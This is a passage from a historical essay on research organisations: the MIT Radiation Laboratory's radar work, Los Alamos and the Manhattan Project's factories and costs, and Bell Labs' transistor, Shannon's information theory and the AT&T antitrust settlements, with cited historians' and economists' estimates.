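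A workshop next to the laboratory built small numbers of radars by hand when they were needed urgently. General Electric had an order for 100 sets of a long-range early-warning radar but did not expect to deliver any before 1945. The workshop made five, the only ones available during the war.

The SCR-584 was most successful against the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that Germany began launching at London in June 1944. In mid-July the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast, and over six weeks the guns destroyed 1,286 flying bombs. On the last day of the main attack they shot down 68 of the 104 detected. Besides the radar, the guns needed an electronic computer from Bell Labs, which predicted where the target would be when the shell arrived, and a fuse from another American laboratory, which exploded the shell when it came close. Because the results depended on all three, no particular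 share of the success can be credited to the Rad Lab.

Other projects went less well. The laboratory's automatic gun-aiming radar for aircraft saw no significant combat. Its H2X radar let bombers attack through cloud, but about half the bombs aimed with it fell more than two miles from the target. The head of the airborne division blamed much of the inaccuracy on poorly trained operators.

### What the money bought

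| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Research at the Rad Lab | About 100 million |
| All OSRD radar research | 157 million |
| All radar equipment bought by the United States | 2,819 million |
| Equipment designed at the Rad Lab | About 1,350 million |

MIT's contracts with OSRD totaled $106.8 million, of which 94 per cent went to radar. The full amount is often given as the figure for the Rad Lab alone.

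The armed services spent about $13 on equipment designed at the laboratory for every dollar it spent on research. This shows how much they wanted the radars, but it is not a rate of return, because the $13 was the cost of making the equipment. Research cost so little by comparison that if it made the equipment even 10 per cent more useful, the gain would have been worth more than the laboratory's whole budget.

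### What physicists added to radio engineering

The physicists' success is surprising, since radar was mostly a radio engineering problem. Their main advantage was probably their experience building accelerators, which were large, unreliable machines made from parts they could not buy. They were also used to working on a whole apparatus, while engineers in industry tended to specialise.

But knowledge of radio still mattered a great deal. Alvarez said that Lawson, one of the few early staff with a strong background in amateur radio, "would have earned more than half the monthly payroll" if pay had matched people's contributions to the first microwave radar. Melville Eastham, who made radio instruments, was the first leader of the group that built Loran, a system that let ships and aircraft find their position from radio pulses. The group had only 73 people, but by the end of the war Loran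 stations covered about 30 per cent of the earth's surface.

If the Rad Lab had not existed, Bell Labs would have been the obvious place for the work. It had excellent engineers and manufacturing experience, and it designed important radars of its own. Some companies on the Microwave Committee opposed the Rad Lab's expansion in 1942, arguing that engineering was industry's job. With the magnetron, Bell Labs and the British would certainly have produced good microwave radars, but probably fewer types, and perhaps a year later, because most of the Rad Lab's physicists would have been doing something else. The delay would have been longer for automatic tracking and radar-guided landing, which were not in the original British requests.

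### Germany and Japan

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) judges German and American radar prototypes in 1939 superior to almost all British sets. Britain's main radar chain was already out of date when the war began, but the Royal Air Force had connected it to a control system that could send fighters to meet incoming bombers within minutes. Germany and the United States had nothing comparable.

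Germany then fell behind. Its navy never told the air force about its excellent air-search radar, and when the air force found out, the navy tried to disrupt the air force's dealings with the manufacturer. German scientists often regarded experiments as less prestigious than theory and left them to military engineers. German leaders also expected to be on the offensive, so they were less interested in a device that seemed mainly useful for defence. In early 1943 the Germans recovered a magnetron from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam and soon copied it, but they had lost about three years.

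The dismissals of 1933 are unlikely to be the main reason, because Germany still led six years later. But they did help the Allies. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post at Tübingen, worked on radar at MIT before he went to Los Alamos.

Japan is an even clearer case of talent without results, because it had the crucial device but lacked an organisation to develop it. Its engineers had built a 10-centimetre cavity magnetron by 1939, before Randall and Boot. But the Japanese military took little interest in radar before the war in Europe, and then its army and navy ran separate programmes that sometimes produced incompatible equipment.

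The Office of the Secretary of Defense concludes that large projects need central direction, support from the top and cooperation between the services. That is plausible, but it comes from comparing four countries whose results were already known, and the winners also had far more industry. American services had rivalries too, though the United States could withstand the resulting mistakes more easily than Japan could. In 1944 one of the five hand-built early-warning radars sat in crates on the Pacific island of Saipan for months because the commanders there did not want it. On 27 November Japanese aircraft flew in below the existing radar's coverage and began a series of raids that destroyed eleven bombers and killed 45 Americans.

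The magnetron came from a small university group, not a large, centrally directed laboratory. The group's professor had asked two of its members to look for a stronger source of microwaves. The Rad Lab turned their device into about 150 different radar systems in five years.

### Boston after the laboratory closed

The Rad Lab closed at the end of 1945, but its effect on the Boston area lasted much longer. Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023) studies how wartime research changed places and technologies, using data on every invention that OSRD funded. In Middlesex County, which includes Cambridge, electronics patenting rose almost thirtyfold during the war and was still ten times the prewar rate in 1960. Across the country, wartime research led to new clusters of technology companies, with more start-ups and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat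 think the clusters kept growing because inventors and firms attracted others to the same places.

Middlesex is an extreme case because it had both the Rad Lab and a smaller wartime laboratory at Harvard. The tenfold increase there also overstates the contracts' effect, because electronics grew quickly all over the United States after the war. Only the growth beyond that of places that received less wartime research could be an effect of the contracts.

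The laboratory's staff had come from 69 academic institutions, and most of the physicists went home or to other jobs. MIT's new electronics laboratory started with 26 of them and a million dollars' worth of surplus equipment, and over the next twenty years it gave rise to 14 companies. Boston's cluster therefore did not depend on keeping the whole group together, which makes it less likely that the city's success came only from having so many star scientists in one place.

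Money alone may not have been enough, though. OSRD chose the most capable researchers it could find, so the places that got the most money also tended to have the best people. Military funding continued after the war, and by 1946–47 MIT was spending $8.3 million a year on research, compared with $4.7 million on its academic budget. To separate the effects of money and talent, we would need a case in which a mediocre department received a contract as large as MIT's, which OSRD tried to avoid.

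## Los Alamos and the factories behind it

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, cost about $74 million to the end of 1945, less than the Radiation Laboratory. It belonged to the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the bomb, which spent $1.89 billion over the same period. Most of that money went on factories for fissile material, and the scientists could not make a bomb until the factories supplied it. In the summer of 1944, the scientists found that the weapon they had planned would not work with plutonium. Their response is some of the best evidence of what the group added.

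### Money and people

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, sets out where the money went.

| | Cost to the end of 1945, US$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington State (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
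| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's total spending paid for building and equipping the sites, and the rest for running them. The United States spent more than three times as much on tanks as on the whole project, according to figures from Brookings, a Washington research institute.

Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that Los Alamos barely shows in a graph of the total, since it had a couple of thousand people at most. Far more people worked on the project over the whole war than at its peak, because many soon left and were replaced. Hanford lost a fifth of its construction workers in an average month, often to illness, other jobs or the poor conditions. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000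 people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. He assumed an average turnover of 17 per cent a month, so the true number could be quite different.

### The decision to build

The US government spent only about $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941, but in 1944 the Army was spending $2.5 million a day. Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* explains how a few scientists in Britain did much to bring about this change. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, calculated that a bomb would need much less enriched uranium than physicists had believed. Their estimate was too optimistic, but a British committee adopted their conclusion and sent it to Washington.

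Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, doubted that the bomb was worth the scientists it would take from other work. In the summer of 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain to find out why nothing was happening, and won over Bush and several leading American scientists. By the end of 1942 Bush and Conant were asking President Roosevelt for $400 million, a little over a fifth of what the project eventually cost. Roosevelt agreed, apparently without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein thinks a more careful process could easily have delayed or stopped the project.

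### Groves and Oppenheimer

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had helped to build the Pentagon, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. He secured the highest priority of any wartime project, which let him take steel and labour that other programmes wanted. Wellerstein finds it plausible that Groves was the most indispensable person in the project.

Nobody knew which way of making fissile material would work on a large scale, so Groves paid for several at once. A project with less money would have had to pick one in 1942. Oak Ridge built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, and Groves dropped a fourth. The three plants were originally alternatives, but none worked well enough alone, so engineers ran them in sequence, each feeding the next. Hanford made plutonium in nuclear reactors. The project also built heavy water plants in case the reactors could not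 use graphite, but it hardly needed their product.

Large companies did most of this work. The chemical firm DuPont built and ran Hanford, Union Carbide ran the biggest plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman ran the second biggest. Hardly any of their employees knew what they were making. The Army usually kept secrets by telling each person only what the job required, and Groves extended this practice as far as he could.

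The scientists who were to design the bomb refused to work like that. Many had come from other war laboratories and had seen how much time such rules wasted. In 1942 bomb physics was spread over nine universities and research institutes. Hawkins and colleagues, the laboratory's official historians, say this dispersal seriously hampered even the preliminary measurements. The two sides compromised by putting everyone on an isolated mesa behind guarded fences and letting them talk freely inside. The director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was responsible for security policy as well as science, so no officer could stop scientists from sharing useful information with each other. Groves had planned to put the laboratory under military rule later and make the scientists officers, but the first arrangement worked well enough that he never did.

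Oppenheimer and two colleagues planned for about a hundred scientists at Los Alamos. Whole research groups came from Princeton, Wisconsin, Purdue and elsewhere and brought their equipment, including a cyclotron borrowed from Harvard. This allowed experiments to begin much sooner. The chemistry and metallurgy division alone grew from about twenty people in June 1943 to about 400 in 1945.

Metallurgists at Los Alamos needed special heat-resistant containers, which groups at MIT and other sites made for them. When the metallurgists' requirements changed, the other sites took so long to catch up that work at Los Alamos sometimes had to wait. In April 1944 the laboratory expanded its own container group to avoid these delays. The episode is minor, but it is more direct evidence that working in one place helped than the fond memories of people who were there.

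### The crisis of July 1944

The laboratory had organised itself around the gun, the simpler of its two designs, and meant to use it with both uranium and plutonium. The first tiny samples of plutonium, made in particle accelerators, had shown no problem, but plutonium made in a reactor also contained an unwanted isotope that would set the weapon off too early and waste most of its power. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen. In the summer of 1944 a Los Alamos group under Emilio Segrè confirmed it by measuring plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, and on 17 July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun.

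Hanford's construction camp already had a population of 45,000 that month, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), and the first full-size reactor there was about two months from starting. Its plutonium would be useless unless Los Alamos could make the other design, implosion, work. The Department of Energy describes implosion as a long shot at the time, although the laboratory had taken it more seriously since John von Neumann's visit the previous autumn.

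On 7 August Groves gave the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, a new timetable. He promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. Implosion bombs might be ready in the second quarter of 1945, if the experiments went well.

By then Oppenheimer was already reorganising the laboratory. The Department of Energy dates the change to July, while Hawkins and colleagues date it to August, so it took a few weeks at most. He created two new divisions for implosion, one under Robert Bacher, a physicist from the Radiation Laboratory, and one under George Kistiakowsky. Whole groups moved into them from the old divisions, and the people who had been working on the plutonium gun soon had new jobs. Each group of theorists advised particular experimental groups and attended their meetings. Bacher's division pursued five ways of observing test implosions at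 once, much as Groves had pursued several ways of enriching uranium.

Such a quick change would probably have been much harder in an organisation run like Oak Ridge, where people moving to a new problem would first have had to learn what the problem was, though nobody tested this. However, a board of senior scientists that was supposed to settle technical questions could not keep up and stopped meeting. Smaller committees took over, including the Cowpuncher Committee, so named because its job was to "ride herd on" implosion.

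Oppenheimer also needed many more people, and most of them were not famous physicists. Conant sent every scientist that Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare and hired every civilian machinist he could find, according to Atomic Archive's *Taking Care of Business*. The Army supplied enlisted men with technical training. Hartley Rowe, chief engineer of the United Fruit Company, took charge of turning experimental models into something workshops could produce. A rocket group at the California Institute of Technology made components and ran a backup to the main programme.

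By the spring of 1945 the procurement office had so many urgent orders that it had to divide its top priority rating into three, and deliveries were still late. In May Oppenheimer called a meeting and learned that the purchasing offices in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago had no more buyers than in January 1944, though the orders had multiplied. Limits on salaries had made it hard to hire more. A shortage of clerks had similarly held up Bletchley Park in 1941.

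The laboratory settled on its implosion design in April 1945 and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, one day short of a year after abandoning the plutonium gun.

### What the scientists added

If implosion had failed, the United States would have had only uranium bombs. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, estimates that a second uranium bomb would not have been ready until mid-September 1945, with about two months between bombs. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August used uranium, so that attack would have gone ahead anyway. The Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days later, used plutonium, and Groves expected to have another plutonium bomb by 17 August.

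The laboratory's solution to the 1944 crisis therefore brought the second bomb forward by about five weeks. Historians still argue about how much the two bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed to Japan's surrender, so we can't say whether those five weeks changed the end of the war. The effect on the following months was larger. Popp and colleagues calculate that by the end of 1945 Hanford could supply plutonium for a new bomb about every ten days.

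Wellerstein argues that the bomb was more an achievement of industrial production than of research. Fissile material took about 80 per cent of the money, and its supply determined when the bombs were ready. He thinks the scientists get so much attention partly because the physics was the easiest part to declassify after the war, and partly because people would rather read about Oppenheimer and Richard Feynman than about large buildings. Oppenheimer expressed a similar view in 1945, when he told Congress that the project had needed scientists but that they could never have succeeded alone. He regretted their habit of acting as if "with our own hands we actually did this job".

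The cost figures support Wellerstein less than they seem to, because they don't show what would have happened without each input. Hanford cost more than five times as much as Los Alamos, but all of its wartime plutonium would have sat in storage if Los Alamos had failed. If Segrè's group had missed the problem, the project might have discovered it only when a bomb failed. Much of what the factories did also originated with scientists. One of the uranium methods came from Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor in December 1942.

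The uranium bomb probably did not require such exceptional scientists. Its designers were confident enough in it to use it without a full-scale test, and a competent laboratory without any Nobel laureates could very likely have produced it. Implosion is a much better case for gathering the best people available, since it required new physics, chemistry and engineering in a year. But no merely good laboratory was given the same problem, so we can't tell from the crisis how much worse one would have done.

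More great physicists would not have helped much by the end. Wellerstein's reconstruction of the plutonium shipments implies that Los Alamos had enough for one bomb around the end of May 1945. If the design had been ready then, the test could have taken place perhaps six weeks earlier than it did, but no sooner, because there was not enough plutonium. The shortages of scientists and material ended at almost the same time, which suggests that Groves and Oppenheimer had either divided their resources fairly well or been lucky.

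### Germany

Germany had Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, but it did not have factories like those behind Los Alamos. Popp and colleagues put the wartime budget of Germany's uranium project at 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. At the 1940 exchange rate, 10 million marks was $4 million, just over half the cost of the electricity for one of the Oak Ridge plants.

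The Germans made their decision in early 1942, when Army Ordnance reviewed the research and asked whether a bomb could affect the war. It concluded that a bomb was possible but would take too long, and it expected the war to end soon. In August 1945, the British were holding ten German scientists at a country house and secretly recording them. Walker reports in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that Heisenberg told his colleagues there that they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men in 1942. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker offered a more flattering explanation, that the physicists had not wanted to succeed. A younger colleague, Erich Bagge, privately called this absurd.

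Historians disagree about how good the German science was. Mark Walker thinks the scientists got about as far as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues say that Heisenberg's circle never worked out how a bomb would function, and that the recordings show an "almost unbelievable" ignorance. Walker attributes much of the confusion in the recorded conversations to a lack of news and a desperate wish not to have been outdone.

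The dispute matters less to the outcome than it might seem, because even Popp and colleagues consider a German uranium bomb out of reach however well the physicists understood it. A plutonium bomb would have had a slim chance, and only if an all-out programme had begun by about the middle of 1940. The Allies would also have bombed any factory they found. Better physics could still have mattered earlier, by giving the government a reason to build the factories. Frisch and Peierls gave Britain such a reason in a short memorandum. Popp and colleagues say that nobody in Germany wrote a similar document or asked for one.

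Heisenberg and his colleagues in Germany had a large effect on the Manhattan Project. Walker argues that the American government would hardly have spent so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports of it.

### The Soviet Union and the four-year monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium design, which Soviet intelligence had obtained from several spies. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team. Open discussion within the laboratory had helped it reorganise so quickly, but it also let one well-placed spy learn almost everything.

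Soviet physicists also had their own design, lighter and more powerful, which they tested in 1951. Espionage therefore saved them at most about two years of design work. The real saving may have been less, because they still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium before they could test anything.

Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the bomb, but it still had to build its own factories. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, a share of the population similar to that of the American project. He does not vouch for the number, and it is unclear whether it counts everyone who ever worked on the project. But if it is even roughly right, having the design did little to reduce the labour required. This is probably the best evidence for his view that the bomb was mainly an industrial achievement. The laboratory's work, which had taken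 some of the world's best scientists more than two years, was the part a rival could copy most easily.

The United States also gave up some of its lead. More than 10,000 people left the Manhattan Project in September 1945 alone, while Congress took until the following summer to decide who should run it. Hanford's reactors developed serious problems, and in March 1946 the operators shut one down to preserve it.

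Many of the project's scientists had expected the monopoly to be short. After the war they campaigned for international control of atomic energy, arguing that there was no lasting secret to keep. Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves, who knew how hard the factories had been to build, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. He underestimated how much a government could build quickly once it knew a bomb was possible and was willing to commit almost any resources to making one.

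## Bell Labs and research paid for by a telephone monopoly

The wartime laboratories ran on emergency budgets, and most of their scientists left when the war ended. Bell Labs kept a large group of scientists together for decades in peacetime, using money from telephone bills. It belonged to AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business until 1984. Many people regard it as the best industrial laboratory ever. But it missed some important inventions, and two studies suggest that AT&T's monopoly held back inventors elsewhere.

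### How AT&T paid for research

AT&T's operating companies ran most of the country's local telephone service. They bought their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, which relied on research from Bell Labs. The whole group, known as the Bell System, had 598,000 employees in 1956 (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, 2017).

Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a reasonable return on its investment, so telephone customers ended up paying for the research. From 1966 to 1982 the Bell System spent a steady 2 to 3 per cent of its revenue on research and development. The laboratory had already grown quickly along with the telephone business:

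| | AT&T revenue, US$ billion | Bell Labs staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 3.2 | 6,000 |
| 1955 | 5.3 | 10,000 |
| 1960 | 7.3 | 12,000 |
| 1965 | 11.0 | 15,000 |

About a third of the staff in 1950 were scientists and engineers, and most of them developed telephone equipment. *Fortune* magazine reported in 1989 that about 10 per cent of the budget went to basic research. If the share was similar in 1950, about 600 people worked on basic research, including technicians and other support staff.

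The telephone network gave them plenty of practical problems. A voice fades as it travels along a wire, so long lines needed amplifiers, which used vacuum tubes. Mervin Kelly, a physicist who later became president of Bell Labs, had worked on these tubes early in his career. A National Academies memoir of Kelly says his group increased the tubes' life from 1,000 hours to 80,000, or from six weeks to nine years. But tubes still used a lot of power and eventually burned out, so Kelly wanted an amplifier made from solid material.

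Kelly gave his researchers a lot of freedom in how they worked, but he had a clear idea of what the company needed. Jon Gertner, who wrote a history of Bell Labs, says that Kelly hired the best researchers he could find. Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’* (2025) adds that he then got out of their way, which is only partly true. Kelly started the research programme on solids in 1945, and its semiconductor group brought together theorists, experimenters and chemists. He also pushed AT&T's managers so hard to adopt new technology that he got into many arguments with them.

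### The first transistor

A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger current, so it can work as an amplifier or a switch. The current flows through a semiconductor, a material such as silicon or germanium that conducts electricity less well than a metal. Traces of some impurities give the material extra electrons to carry current, which makes it n-type. Other impurities leave it short of electrons, which makes it p-type. The missing electrons leave gaps, called holes, that move through the material like positive charges.

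Several laboratories had learned from wartime radar research how to make much purer silicon and germanium. In April 1945 William Shockley, a theorist at Bell Labs, proposed putting a metal plate close to a thin film of silicon. He expected a voltage on the plate to change the number of electrons free to move in the film, and so control the current through it. But when his colleagues tried this, the effect was about 1,500 times weaker than he had calculated.

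John Bardeen, another theorist, joined the group that October and had an explanation by March 1946. He suggested that electrons became trapped at the silicon's surface, where they shielded the interior from the plate. The group then studied surfaces for more than a year. The rest of the story comes mostly from laboratory notebooks, which Riordan and Hoddeson (1997), in *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*, used to reconstruct it:

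1. On 17 November 1947 the experimenter Walter Brattain tried a suggestion from the chemist Robert Gibney. He found that putting the semiconductor in a conducting liquid overcame the shielding.
2. Four days later Bardeen and Brattain had an amplifier that used a drop of liquid, but it responded too slowly to be useful.
3. On 8 December they replaced the silicon with germanium of a kind developed at Purdue University in Indiana. The amplifier now increased the signal's power 330 times.
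4. To get a faster response, Brattain replaced the liquid with a spot of gold, which he meant to insulate from the germanium with a thin layer of oxide. By mistake there was no oxide, and the gold touched the germanium.
5. On 15 December they found that a positive voltage on the gold increased the current at a nearby metal point. They had expected a negative voltage to do this. Bardeen realised that holes were flowing from the gold into the germanium and on to the metal point.
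6. Bardeen suggested putting two contacts a few thousandths of an inch apart. Brattain wrapped gold foil around the edge of a plastic wedge, slit it along the edge and pressed it against the germanium. It worked on 16 December, and a week later the laboratory's executives listened to amplified speech through headphones.

In his Nobel lecture, Bardeen (1956) said that nobody had anticipated this way of making an amplifier when the research began. The discovery was partly an accident, but Bardeen and Brattain recognised it at once because they had been trying to build an amplifier for two years.

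Working together clearly helped them. Gibney's suggestion led to the first success, and Bardeen was often beside Brattain during the experiments. The two also shared an office with another experimenter, but only because the laboratory was short of space, so nobody at Bell Labs seems to have planned the arrangement that some managers copy.

### Shockley's junction transistor

Shockley led the group but had little to do with the final experiments. He wanted his earlier design included in the patent, but the company's lawyers found that Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea years before. The patent named only Bardeen and Brattain as inventors, which frustrated Shockley.

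He worked mostly alone and designed a better transistor within weeks. On 23 January 1948 he described a thin p-type layer between two n-type layers. The middle layer acts as a barrier to electrons, and a small positive voltage lowers the barrier and lets many more across. He showed the design to his assistant but told nobody else in the group for almost a month.

On 18 February their colleague John Shive reported that a transistor also worked with its contacts on opposite sides of a thin piece of germanium. Bardeen and Brattain had thought the holes flowed mainly along the surface, but in Shive's device the holes must have passed through the interior. Shockley's design required this kind of flow, and he immediately explained the design to the meeting. Riordan and Hoddeson do not know why he had kept it secret. He may have been unsure of it, or afraid that Bardeen and Brattain would publish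 first. Competition with talented colleagues seems to have made him work harder, but it also made him less willing to share his ideas.

Nobody could build Shockley's transistor yet, because ordinary germanium consisted of many small crystals, and most of the electrons crossing the middle layer would disappear before reaching the other side. Gordon Teal, a chemist, wanted to grow large single crystals, in which electrons would last 20 to 100 times longer. Shockley thought this unnecessary. Late in 1949 Jack Morton, who was in charge of turning the transistor into a product, gave Teal modest support. Teal and Morgan Sparks made the first practical junction transistor in April 1950, 27 months after Shockley designed it.

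Western Electric began using the original transistor in telephone equipment in 1952, but the junction transistor made a large semiconductor industry possible. Shockley was right about its design but wrong about the material, and in a small laboratory his opinion might have ended Teal's work. Bell Labs was large enough for Teal to get help from another manager.

### Purdue and Paris

Purdue was close to the same discovery. A graduate student there, Ralph Bray, had noticed that germanium's resistance near a metal contact was 10 to 100 times lower than it should have been. He did not recognise that holes entering from the contact were the cause. Bray (1997), in *A Case Study in Serendipity*, says the main difference was that Bell Labs was looking for an amplifier and Purdue was not. Purdue's group had also shrunk after the war, and its members had few of the informal discussions that were common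 at Bell Labs.

In late January 1948, while the transistor was still secret, Brattain met Seymour Benzer of Purdue at a conference. Benzer said that somebody should put a second contact next to the first and measure what happened. Brattain, who had done almost exactly that, said it would be a very good experiment and walked away.

Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists, invented the transistor independently in a house outside Paris while making germanium components for a subsidiary of the American company Westinghouse. Mataré had noticed during the war that one contact on a piece of germanium could sometimes affect the current through another. With purer germanium from Welker, he got reliable amplification in June 1948. Riordan (2005), in *How Europe Missed The Transistor*, rules out copying because Bell Labs did not announce its transistor until 30 June, but he thinks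 Bell's published explanation probably influenced Mataré and Welker's patent application in August.

Mataré's success suggests that Bell Labs brought the first transistor forward by only about six months. It probably contributed much more to the transistor's later development. By May 1949 the French telephone service was using some of Mataré and Welker's transistors, and a French technical journal judged them more stable than the American ones. But the French government was more interested in nuclear power, support for the pair declined, and both men had left Paris by 1952. Bell Labs had people working on crystals, manufacturing and new designs at the same time, and AT&T was a guaranteed customer. Without Bell Labs, the junction transistor might have taken several more years.

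### Claude Shannon

In 1948 Bell Labs also published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* by Claude Shannon, a 32-year-old mathematician. He had developed the theory over several years, largely alone and alongside war work on codes and gun-aiming systems, and had needed very little equipment.

Shannon measured information by how unpredictable a message is. If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per symbol, in bits, is

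H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin gives one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time gives only 0.47, so a good code could record 1,000 tosses in about 470 zeros and ones. Shannon also showed that every communication channel has a maximum rate. For a line with a range of frequencies W, a signal of power S and random noise of power N, that rate is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

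A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second.

Shannon proved that a suitable code can make errors on a noisy line as rare as anyone likes, at any rate below the line's maximum. Most engineers had assumed that reducing errors would always mean sending more slowly or using more power. In his proof, Shannon showed that codes chosen at random are good on average, so at least one good code must exist. He did not show how to build a practical one, and engineers did not get close to his limit until the 1990s.

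Shannon was less isolated than he sometimes appears. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had studied the measurement of information at Bell Labs in the 1920s. Shannon's paper includes an error-correcting code by his colleague Richard Hamming and credits another colleague, John Tukey, with the word "bit". Several people, including Norbert Wiener at MIT and Jacques Laplume in France, published similar formulas for the maximum rate at about the same time, but none of them had Shannon's theorem about errors.

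Shannon mainly needed Bell Labs for a salary and the time to follow his own interests. A good university could have provided both, and he moved to MIT in 1956. His case is a much weaker argument than the transistor for keeping so many scientists and engineers in one organisation.

### What Bell Labs missed

Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret. Its managers feared that people would make fewer calls if a machine might record their conversations. A company with competitors might have worried more that a rival would sell one.

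Bell Labs also missed the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959, using methods that Bell Labs had helped to develop. Morton doubted that large circuits would be practical, because one faulty component could ruin the circuit. If 99 per cent of components work, only 37 per cent of circuits with 100 components will. His reasoning was sound, but manufacturers soon made components far more reliable. AT&T also needed small circuits less than missile makers did, since telephone exchanges had plenty of room.

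The Picturephone was an expensive mistake of another kind, because its engineers solved a hard technical problem without finding out whether customers cared about it. AT&T began selling this video telephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970 for $160 a month and hoped to have as many as a million sets in use by 1980, but it never had more than about 500. Few people wanted to pay so much for a telephone that worked only with other Picturephones, and each call used about 250 times the bandwidth of an ordinary call.

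### The patents Bell had to share in 1956

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment and asked a court to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up. Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

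Watzinger and colleagues tested whether free access to the patents helped other inventors. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted how often other companies cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others, matched by year, field and number of citations before 1949.

The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955, as news of the settlement was spreading, Bell's patents received more, and over the next six years they had 17 per cent more citations than they would otherwise have had. Young, small firms and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. General Electric, Westinghouse and two other companies that already had access to the patents cited them no more than before. This makes it less likely that citations rose simply because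 Bell's fields were becoming more popular.

Almost all of the increase was outside telecommunications. Other firms could now use Bell's telephone patents, but they had hardly anyone to sell to because AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study.

The 17 per cent increase is small in absolute terms, from about 0.115 citations per patent each year to 0.135. The study also found a 25 per cent rise in patenting in the narrow fields where Bell had patents. This is weaker evidence because many of these fields might have grown faster anyway.

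Bell's knowledge spread through people who left as well as through patents. Teal moved to Texas Instruments in 1953, and Shockley started his own company in California in 1956. Gordon Moore, who worked for Shockley and later co-founded Intel, said the government's lawsuit and Bell's liberal licensing had allowed the semiconductor industry "to really get started".

### The break-up of 1984

The government sued again in 1974 because competitors complained that AT&T would not connect their equipment and long-distance services to its local networks. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect two years later. Many people feared the break-up would ruin Bell Labs.

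Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, examined 232 narrow areas of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974. They compared these with other areas in the same broader fields. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups, but from 1982 to 1990 it was 19 per cent higher in Bell's areas than the comparison predicted (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 31 per cent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches.

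Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the effect of the break-up on Bell itself by comparing its successors with an average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's patenting before the break-up. The successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a fall of 24 per cent. A similar comparison showed that they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year.

Software patents were becoming more common at the time, and a new patent court may have encouraged companies to file more patents. Leaving out software and data patents reduced the overall increase only from 19 to 16 per cent. In 1983, telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, so they were probably doing more research as well as filing more patents.

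The study is less convincing about basic science. Watzinger and Schnitzer point to four Nobel Prizes for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. But one was for the fractional quantum Hall effect, an unexpected behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields. Bell physicists reported it in 1982, before the break-up took effect. Most of the damage to Bell Labs may have come later. In 1996 AT&T put most of the laboratory into a new company, Lucent, which ran into serious financial trouble after 2000. Lucent's successor largely withdrew from basic physics in 2008.

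### Who benefited, and why the model is hard to copy

The two studies suggest that the country benefited more from Bell's research when AT&T had less power to keep other companies out. They do not show that having so many scientists in one laboratory did harm, because neither the 1956 settlement nor the 1984 break-up dispersed the scientists. Much of the benefit may have come from combining a strong laboratory with patents that anyone could use, as the 1956 settlement did outside telecommunications.

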